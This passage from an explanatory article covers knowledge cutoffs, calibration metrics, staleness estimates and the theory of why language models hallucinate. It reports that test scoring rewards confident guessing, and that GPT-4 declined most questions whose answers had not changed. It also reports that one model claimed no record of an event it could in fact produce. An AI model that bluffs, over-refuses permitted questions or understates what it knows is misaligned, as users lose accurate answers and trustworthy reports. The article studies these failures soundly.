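# Why language models are overconfident about facts newer than their training data

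## Knowledge cutoffs, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, books and code, by having it predict each next word and adjusting billions of internal numbers when the prediction is poor. Anything the model can say about the world without looking things up comes from those numbers. The developer must at some point stop collecting documents and start training. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A post-cutoff question is one whose correct answer depends on something after that date.

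People keep using a language model long after its training data ends, so chatbots are often asked about newer facts. Many models answer these questions in the same assured tone they use for questions about 2010, while some decline to answer. Explaining why, and whether a model could do better, first requires knowing where its knowledge ends and what it means for a program to be confident.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

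Developers usually publish the cutoff as a single month, which makes it look more precise than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, the documentation page for a small model released in October 2025, gives two dates, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a larger model, defines the first kind of date as the one through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the training data includes public web data up to February 2025 and other material, such as non-public data from third parties. The data from after February is probably mostly that other material, which may contain little news. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that in some domains users may find the knowledge stops at January 2025,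 fourteen months earlier.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) traced gaps of this sort to their causes in an earlier generation of open models, whose training data they could search. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, fetched a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best, which can differ from its reported cutoff. RedPajamas, a model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, did best on versions from mid-2019. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on five more models and also checked how up to date models' answers are on 18 recurring facts.

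Old copies account for the lag. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a batch collected in 2023 includes many article versions going back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data predated 2023. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses versions of an article that differ by a few words, and sometimes even exact copies. The Falcon web dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included its articles, copied on other sites. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020, did match their reported Wikipedia date because the Pile included the March 2020 copy three times. Removing those repeats moved the effective cutoff earlier.

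If a fact changed in 2021, the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff may still contain many statements of the old version and few of the new one. The model can therefore be out of date even about changes that happened before its cutoff.

Another reason training data is thin for the last months before a cutoff is that people keep writing about an event for years, in follow-up stories, encyclopedia edits, court cases and anniversary pieces. A collection that stops four weeks after the event has only the first reports. Crawling adds a further delay, though it seems modest for news. In *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable index of 1.3 billion Common Crawl news articles, the monthly counts by crawl date and by publication date are similar. A larger drop in supply starts around mid-2023, when many publishers began telling Common Crawl's crawler not to collect their pages, though *Infini-News*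 doesn't claim that this caused the drop. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found a similar thinning in the models of its time. On questions generated from daily news, accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in every model tested, even though that was the cutoff only for GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that common training sets may overrepresent text from before that date.

The accuracy of current models declines in much the same way. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public around that time. Guessing scores 25%. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall in October 2025 and reaches its floor in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the model's cutoff. By topic, accuracy reaches its floor in March 2026 for market movements, June for sectors and supply chains,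 and August for economic and policy news. OpenAI states a cutoff of February 16, 2026 for GPT-5.6-Sol, but that model's accuracy doesn't reach its floor until June.

Stated cutoffs can also be too late. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models only a date and asked them to recall which way the market had moved then. A model's knowledge could end as much as eight months before the vendor's stated cutoff. The two benchmarks test different things, and a measured cutoff depends on the subject and the test, so they may give different cutoffs for the same model.

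Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also teaches a model when to decline to answer. This complicates tests that let a model say it does not know, because a model that declines every question about events after a certain date looks the same from outside as one whose data stops there. For this reason, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) counted refusals separately in *LLMLagBench*, which put 1,713 news questions to a large set of models and told them to write "I don't know" where that applied. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, while its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suspect two phases of training with different end dates. They found a single drop for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on October 29, 2023, with a refusal rate of 99% afterwards.

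That version of GPT-4o may have contained slightly more recent information than its answers showed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting, which fits its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they added a line to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The meeting had become public only on November 8.

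The natural reading is that the training data ran past October and that the first answer was a trained habit. Paleka and colleagues caution that the press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. This is also only one question to one model. Either way, the first answer left out something the model could produce, and changing the date in the prompt was enough to bring it out. A "no record" answer is therefore weak evidence about what a model's training data contained.

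Developers also put a model's knowledge cutoff and today's date in prompts for ordinary use. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the standard prompt for Meta's Llama models gives a cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date. The templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 also pair the two. A model given both dates can work out how old its knowledge is, though whether that helps depends on the question.

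### Five kinds of question

Take a Llama model whose data ends in December 2023, and suppose someone asks it who will win the 2028 US presidential election. This is an event still in the future, and it is the only one of the five kinds that the wording always gives away. The verb and the year show that nobody knows yet. The model need not even know its own cutoff. (An explicit late date can expose other post-cutoff questions too, provided the model compares it with the cutoff.)

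Suppose the question is instead how much text Claude Fable 5.1 can take in at once. Anthropic released that model in September 2026, after the Llama model's cutoff. Now suppose the same question is asked about "Claude Ballad 6", which no company has made. The Llama model could in principle detect that it has no record of either name, which would be reason enough to abstain, but it cannot determine from the wording which one is real. If it answers that Claude Fable 5.1 does not exist, it commits premise denial, a claim that something does not exist based only on the model's own lack of information. If it describes Claude Ballad 6, it produces a confabulation, an answer that was never correct. An unfamiliar name could also belong to something old and obscure. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a "New Tail" of facts from after the cutoff from a "Forgotten Past"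 that the web barely covers.

A new event involving a known person is harder for a model to detect. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, asked for the date on which Adan Canto died. The actor died on January 8, 2024, days after the Llama model's cutoff. Everything in the training data describes him as alive, so the question is a hint that he died after the cutoff, although the user could be mistaken. A question about what Canto is working on now would contain no such hint.

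When a fact has changed since a model's cutoff, a question about it gives no hint of the change. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, so a question about which province a town belongs to can have a new answer even if it is worded the same as in 2023. The model is likely to give the outdated answer, and can do so even if it has seen news of the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on the Vietnamese reform. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer for 89 to 100% of the places whose change they had learned. A test that named the reform would have counted the same models as up to date.

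### Where confidence comes from

If a question gives no sign that it concerns facts newer than the model's training data, the model's confidence might still provide one. Researchers estimate that confidence from three sources, and have many methods for computing and correcting it.

The first is the probability of the output words. At every step, a model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This is the probability that the text comes next, not the probability that it is true. An answer repeated in thousands of documents tends to get a high probability whether or not it is still correct. Different phrasings of the same answer, such as "15 November" and "November 15", also split the probability between them.

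A model can also state a number when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, so it need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the same answer comes back. This works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, and Jia used 20 answers per date in place of those probabilities. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent, so 20 identical outdated answers count as full confidence.

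### Calibration and ranking

Wherever the number comes from, it should match how often the model is right. That match is calibration: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. When confidence runs above accuracy, the model is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

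$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in group *b*, and acc and conf are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 120 answers at 90% confidence, of which 108 are right, and 80 answers at 70% confidence, of which 56 are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

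A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This model got 164 answers right, or 82%. If it had given every answer 82% confidence, its ECE would still be 0, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates the two. Here, it is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that always gives 82% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model with two levels of confidence scores 0.66, so its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only modestly well, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

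Now let time pass. A quarter of the facts change, at random, and the model's confidence stays where it was. Assume that no change happens to make a wrong answer right. Of the 108 correct answers at 90% confidence, 81 are still correct, and of the 56 at 70%, 42 are. Accuracy is now 67.5% in the first group and 52.5% in the second:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{120}{200}\times 0.225 + \frac{80}{200}\times 0.175 = 0.205$$

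The model has become about 20 points overconfident without anything in it changing. AUROC drops as well, from 0.66 to 0.58.

An average over mixed questions can hide this overconfidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about settled facts and 100 about post-cutoff facts, all at 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the first set and 65 of the second right. It is right on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Scoring the two sets separately shows that it is 15 points overconfident on the post-cutoff questions.

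Lowering every confidence by the same factor can correct a model's overall calibration, but it does not help identify which answers have expired. In the 200-answer example, someone who knew that a quarter of the facts had changed could multiply every confidence by three quarters. The two levels would become 67.5% and 52.5%, and ECE would return to 0. AUROC would stay at 0.58, because multiplying every confidence by the same number does not change their order. A quarter of the correct answers expired at each level of confidence, so confidence carries no information about which ones expired. Real facts do not change at random. Officeholders change more often than birthplaces, for example, so a model can use the type of fact to judge whether an answer may have expired, even when the question gives no other clue.

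## What a model can infer about the time after its cutoff

A model's training data contains nothing about events after the cutoff, so part of its overconfidence about later facts is logically unavoidable, whatever the model's size or design. But the data does cover a long period of change before the cutoff, and a model could in principle use that history to work out how far to trust an old answer.

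### Two worlds with the same past

Two hypothetical worlds are identical until the end of 2023. In March 2024, Mara Lind, the head of a company, resigns in one world and stays in the other. In each world, a developer trains a language model on text from 2023 and earlier.

The two developers collect the same documents, because everything written up to that date is the same in both worlds. They also use the same training program and the same random choices, so their models end up with the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In mid-2025, someone in each world asks the model who runs the company. Because the models and the question are identical, both models answer "Mara Lind" with the same confidence, even though she still runs the company in only one of the worlds.

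It makes no difference how one reads the confidence. Word probabilities, a stated percentage, agreement among repeated answers and the numbers inside the model all depend only on the weights and the question, which are the same in both worlds. A method that reads only the model therefore cannot detect this particular resignation. If the two worlds were equally likely, a method could report 50% and be perfectly calibrated, but it would report 50% in both, and its AUROC at telling them apart would be exactly 0.5. (Real training runs involve random shuffling, so their weights differ a little. The shuffling has nothing to do with Lind, so the difference is no help.)

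In practice, a model can receive information from after its cutoff. Its training data may include documents newer than the official cutoff, as GPT-4o's apparently did. A user who asks why Lind resigned supplies the news in the question. Web searches and classifiers fitted to labels from after the cutoff also bring in later information. By contrast, a November 2023 announcement that Lind planned to leave would be in the training data whether or not Lind later resigned. It would make the resignation more likely without settling whether it happened.

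The argument also concerns only one particular change. The training data describes thousands of earlier departures, so both models could learn how often company heads leave. If they also had the date of the question, they could work out how much time had passed since their cutoff. They still couldn't determine whether Lind had resigned, but they could use the departure rate and the elapsed time to estimate how confident to be in naming her.

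### How far confidence should fall

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) defines the "temporal staleness" of a fact, τ, as the chance that it has expired by the time of the question, given that it was true at the cutoff. The model may also have been wrong at the cutoff, so its confidence when asked should be *c*(1 − τ), where *c* is its confidence at the cutoff. This ignores the rare case in which a change makes a wrong answer right.

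The definition doesn't supply a value for τ. The simplest way to get one is to assume that an office changes hands at a constant rate of *r* times per year. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short intervals, each with a chance of about *rt*/*n* of a change. The chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − *rt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the intervals shrink. So

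$$\tau = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Suppose heads of companies like Lind's change once every five years on average, so *r* = 0.2, and the question comes 1.5 years after the cutoff. Then *rt* = 0.3 and τ = 1 − 0.741, or 26%. An answer that deserved 95% confidence at the cutoff now deserves 0.95 × 0.741, about 70%. The same 95% falls at very different speeds for other kinds of fact:

| Average rate of change | At the cutoff | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
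|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years (*r* = 0.02) | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| Once in 5 years (*r* = 0.2) | 95% | 86% | 70% | 52% |
| Once a year (*r* = 1) | 95% | 58% | 21% | 5% |

The correction needs both *t* and *r*. If a model treats the date of the question as the date of its cutoff, then *t* = 0, the factor is exp(0) = 1, and the confidence stays at 95% even if the model has an excellent estimate of *r*. A model that has the date but no estimate of *r* can only lower its confidence in every answer by the same factor, which leaves the order of the answers by confidence unchanged.

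*t* can even change which of two answers is more likely to be correct. At the cutoff, an answer about an office that changes hands every five years might have a 95% chance of being correct, and an answer about a fact that changes every fifty years an 80% chance. Eighteen months later, those chances are 70% and 78%.

The model should measure *t* from the date its knowledge of that fact ends, which may be well before the published cutoff. If its training data mostly reflects the world a year before that cutoff, *t* is 2.5 and the model's confidence in Lind should be 58%.

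A constant rate is a crude assumption for facts that change on a schedule. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) give the example of "the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens", which stays true for four years. The chance that it has changed is close to zero until the next Games and close to 100% afterwards, so estimating it requires knowing when the fact became true as well as how long such facts last. A model can learn such schedules from text that predates its cutoff, so the two-worlds argument doesn't rule out a better formula.

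Zhang and Choi tried this kind of correction on T5, an older language model that answered from memory. They trained it on answers from 2018 and tested it on 322 questions with answers from 2021, by which time 157 of the answers had changed. A separate model estimated how long each fact was likely to last, and Zhang and Choi multiplied T5's confidence by the estimated chance that the fact would last more than three years. The expected calibration error fell from 0.265 to 0.131. Lowering confidence by the same total amount, but evenly across all questions, reduced the error only to 0.180. So the estimates for individual facts were useful, although most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall.

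The correction didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.766 before it and 0.765 after. There may have been little to gain on these questions, since even with knowledge of which answers had changed, setting their confidence to zero gave 0.749. Zhang and Choi also supplied the three-year gap, *t*, so the experiment tested whether a system can estimate *r* when given *t*.

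Mohsin and colleagues assert that models cannot reliably tell timeless facts from those that expire. Zhang and Choi's duration model is some evidence that models can learn the difference from text. On real search questions, its estimates were within three years of the true duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. But they trained it only for that task, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot makes the distinction unprompted. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared the constant-rate formula with classifiers that use a model's internal numbers. The formula picked out changed facts with an AUROC of 0.709, but only 0.5, the same as chance, when a fact had no earlier changes to count.

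### What next-word training calibrates

The 95% that the correction starts from also comes from training. Next-word training pushes a model's probabilities towards calibration, but only on text like its training data.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, averaged over all the training text. Suppose 80% of the documents that contain the words "the company's chief executive," continue with Lind's name and 20% with her predecessor's. The average loss is lowest, at 0.500, when the model matches those proportions by giving Lind a probability of 80% and her predecessor 20%. Giving Lind 95% raises the loss to 0.640, and giving her 60% raises it to 0.592.

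The 80% is a share of documents, not the chance that Lind runs the company. The loss is also averaged only over training documents, none of which are from 2025, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still be badly overconfident about 2025.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version of this argument. It takes all the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and defines δ as the gap between how often the model produces one of them and how often one occurs in the distribution of training text. If one multiplies the probabilities of these statements by a factor *s*, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has magnitude δ. Whenever δ isn't zero, then, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a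 small δ after training.

This is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns only one threshold, and a model that gave every statement equal probability would pass. Later training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model is well calibrated after next-word training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

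### Errors on facts without a pattern

The main result of Kalai and colleagues is that a model with this kind of calibration must make some false statements. They call any plausible false statement a hallucination, so the term covers both confabulations and outdated answers. Their proof compares producing statements with the seemingly easier task of judging them.

They assume a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (*V*) and the rest errors (*E*), and training text that contains only valid ones. The judging task, which they name Is-It-Valid, presents a statement that is, with equal chance, either a valid one drawn from the distribution of training text or an error picked at random from *E*. Any language model can do this task. One looks up the probability it gives to the statement and accepts the statement if that exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write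 err for the chance that the model produces an error when it generates text, and err<sub>iiv</sub> for the share of Is-It-Valid cases it misjudges. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the 1/(2|*E*|) probability with which the task presents it. Suppose instead that the model rejects valid statements that make up, say, a tenth of training text. Because δ is small, the model must assign about a tenth of its own probability to statements it rejects. It can assign each valid one at most 1/|*E*|, or |*V*|/|*E*| in total, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

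The subtracted terms can be small, as they are for birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 30% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, at least 58% of the birthday statements it generates are false.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from its training data. Both are consistent with the theorem because their δ is large, since the text they produce has very different frequencies from the training distribution.

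How many statements a model must misjudge depends on the facts. Spelling follows patterns that carry over to new words, but one person's birthday is no guide to another's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once in the data. It rests on an old estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, birthdays that appear once indicate how many a model has never seen. With *N* training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

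$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. The model's error rate is then at least 19%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with perfect calibration in their sense that does hardly any worse than this, so there is little room to raise the bound.

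The theorem assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in training. After the cutoff, they start to ask about people and products that the data never mentions, so the singleton rate underestimates the share of unseen facts. The calculation also leaves out facts that have changed. Lind's name may appear ten thousand times, which adds nothing to the singleton rate, but the answer is still wrong if she has left. Such a change also breaks the assumption that training text is valid, at least when validity is judged on the day of the question. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions and faulty training data as further causes of error, but they derive no bound for errors caused by changes in the world after the cutoff.

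### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where next-word training makes it guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for abstaining, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a mistake.

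They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself (no relation to the *t* for time above). A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6.

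OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below applies the 3-point penalty to the post's figures.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

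o4-mini is slightly ahead on the usual score, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty it falls far behind, and a model that declined every question would outscore both. Neither model answered under that rule, so the last column illustrates the scoring but doesn't show how they would respond to it.

Simple arithmetic shows that tests reward guessing. It is harder to establish that tests are a main reason why models guess, because a test affects a model only if its developer trains or selects models to do well on it. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical". It includes no experiment in which a developer changes the scoring and trains a new model.

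### Abstaining with no sign that anything is missing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have been trained just to predict the next word. To show that other models can avoid them, they describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate them.

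The counterexample works only for facts that don't change. If the database listed the heads of companies as of the end of 2023, about a quarter of those entries would be wrong by the middle of 2025, at the rate used above. The program would still return the outdated entries exactly as it returns the symbol for gold, because it abstains only when it finds no entry.

A language model has the same difficulty under the proposed scoring. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 95% confident in Lind expects to gain 0.8 points by answering. If the real chance is 70%, it loses about 0.2 on average. The penalty gives the model good reason to abstain when its confidence is low, but here it is high. To abstain at the right time, the model would need to correct its confidence for *r* and *t*, which brings the 95% below the threshold about 14 months after the cutoff. Training with penalties could teach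 that correction if the questions included facts that had changed since the cutoff. On questions from before the cutoff, the model would keep earning points with full confidence in Lind.

OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know," whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how confident to be. A model with an outdated record has to do the same, because its knowledge is also partial. If a product was released after the cutoff, the model may at least detect that it has no record of it.

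A model could still avoid every outdated answer by declining all questions about things that might change. For offices like Lind's, after 18 months, it would give up about 70 correct answers in 100 to avoid 30 wrong ones. Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4, in 2023, declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. Errors about changed facts are therefore avoidable only if one accepts many needless refusals. The two-worlds argument implies that better training can reduce the number of these refusals but not eliminate them, as long as the model has only its weights and the question.

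Mohsin and colleagues go further and claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They list all possible models and all possible questions, and define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on. They count any output other than the designated answer as a failure, including "I don't know". The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but it has no bearing on whether a model can abstain when it should.

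### Learning to detect unfamiliar questions

A model that cannot tell which facts have changed might still detect questions unlike those it trained on, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns only from familiar inputs and must then sort new ones into familiar and unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examines when an algorithm can get close to the best possible detector, given enough familiar examples.

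Under mild conditions on the detectors available, it is provably impossible to learn the best detector from familiar inputs alone when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, meaning that the same input can come from either source. The best detector labels such an input familiar if unfamiliar inputs are rare, and unfamiliar if they are common. The training examples contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show how common those inputs are.

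*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Detection becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between them, but the number of examples needed may have no limit that can be stated in advance unless the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region.

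These theorems concern detectors that must work for a whole range of possible inputs, so they don't show how well one detector does on one model's questions. They do clarify which post-cutoff questions a detector could recognize as new. "Who runs the company?" has the same wording in 2023 and in 2025, so the old and new questions overlap completely. Zhang and Choi likewise treat a shift in the questions people ask and a shift in the correct answers as separate problems. Detecting unfamiliar questions addresses only the first.

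A question that mentions the year 2027 is very different from any news in the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff, so a detector can use that difference. New names are harder to detect because they can look familiar. "Claude Fable 5.1" resembles older product names, and a newly elected politician may share a name with someone in the training data.

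## How calibration methods work on questions the training data covers

An answer that deserved confidence *c* at the cutoff deserves only *c*(1 − τ) later. In the Mara Lind example, *c* was given as 95%, but in practice someone has to measure it. Researchers have developed several methods for this, and some of them bring confidence close to accuracy on questions that the training data covers. The methods rely on different kinds of evidence, so they fail in different ways on facts from after the cutoff.

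### Temperature scaling

A neural network that chooses among *K* options first computes a score for each one, called a logit, which can be any number. It then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling adds one step, which is to divide every logit by the same number *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit of option *i*. A *T* of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger *T* makes them more even. Suppose three options have logits of 4, 1 and 0. The top option gets 94% when *T* is 1 and 67% when *T* is 2.5. The same option ranks first at any temperature, so the correction never changes the model's answer or its accuracy.

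Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, chose the value of *T* that gave the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held back from training. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013 for a network that sorted images into 100 classes, and from 0.080 to 0.041 for one that sorted news articles into 20 categories. A more flexible correction, with a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the image network's ECE to 0.255, because a small held-out set has too few examples to estimate that many weights reliably.

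Dividing the logits by a single number works well because the networks were overconfident in a uniform way. Guo and colleagues observed that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. The division reverses much of that increase.

The same correction can work on language models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an Anthropic model's probabilities were badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three tests.

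Guo and colleagues state that these calibration methods require the held-out examples and the test examples to come from the same distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues examined what happens when the distributions differ. They blurred and otherwise corrupted test images, and a temperature chosen on clean images worked less well as the corruption increased.

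A temperature *T* chosen on questions from before the cutoff corrects for the model's overconfidence about that period. Choosing *T* again on recent questions would raise *T* and lower the model's average confidence, but the same *T* would apply to facts that don't change, such as birthplaces, and to facts that do, such as who heads a company.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, though most questions put to a chatbot don't come with a list of options. Their base models had been trained only to predict the next word and had up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger models were well calibrated when the options were lettered and they only had to pick a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest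 model picked that option too rarely. This is a bad sign for questions about facts that have changed, since every answer the model learned may be wrong.

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues first had the model generate an answer. In a new prompt, they then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True).

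Measuring P(True) requires no training, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples to the prompt improved its calibration, and on short-answer questions, showing the model several of its other attempts also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more likely to be right than answers in general.

P(True) can catch an unlucky guess, since a model may generate an answer and then rate it as unlikely to be true. This does not work for outdated answers, because the same weights generate the answer and judge it. If Lind's name appears thousands of times in the training data, "Mara Lind" gets a high probability at both steps.

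Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, taken from a large trivia dataset called TriviaQA, they had the model generate 30 answers and used the fraction that were right as the target. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these targets.

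On trivia questions outside the training set, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also depended on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. So P(IK) depends on what each model has learned, but only a little. This is a problem for post-cutoff questions, because a question about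 who runs a famous company looks easy even if the answer has changed since the model was trained.

The scores transferred unevenly to other tasks. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, and it gave low scores to nearly everything. Adding three more tasks to the training raised the AUROC on school maths problems, which were not in the training, from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also turned underconfidence on those problems into overconfidence. So it may be hard to predict even the direction of the error on a new kind of question.

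The training targets depend on an answer key, which can be out of date. If the key is as old as the model's training data, 30 identical answers naming Lind all count as correct, and the model learns to report high confidence about who runs the company, even if Lind has since left.

### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, but the models people talk to have been post-trained. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

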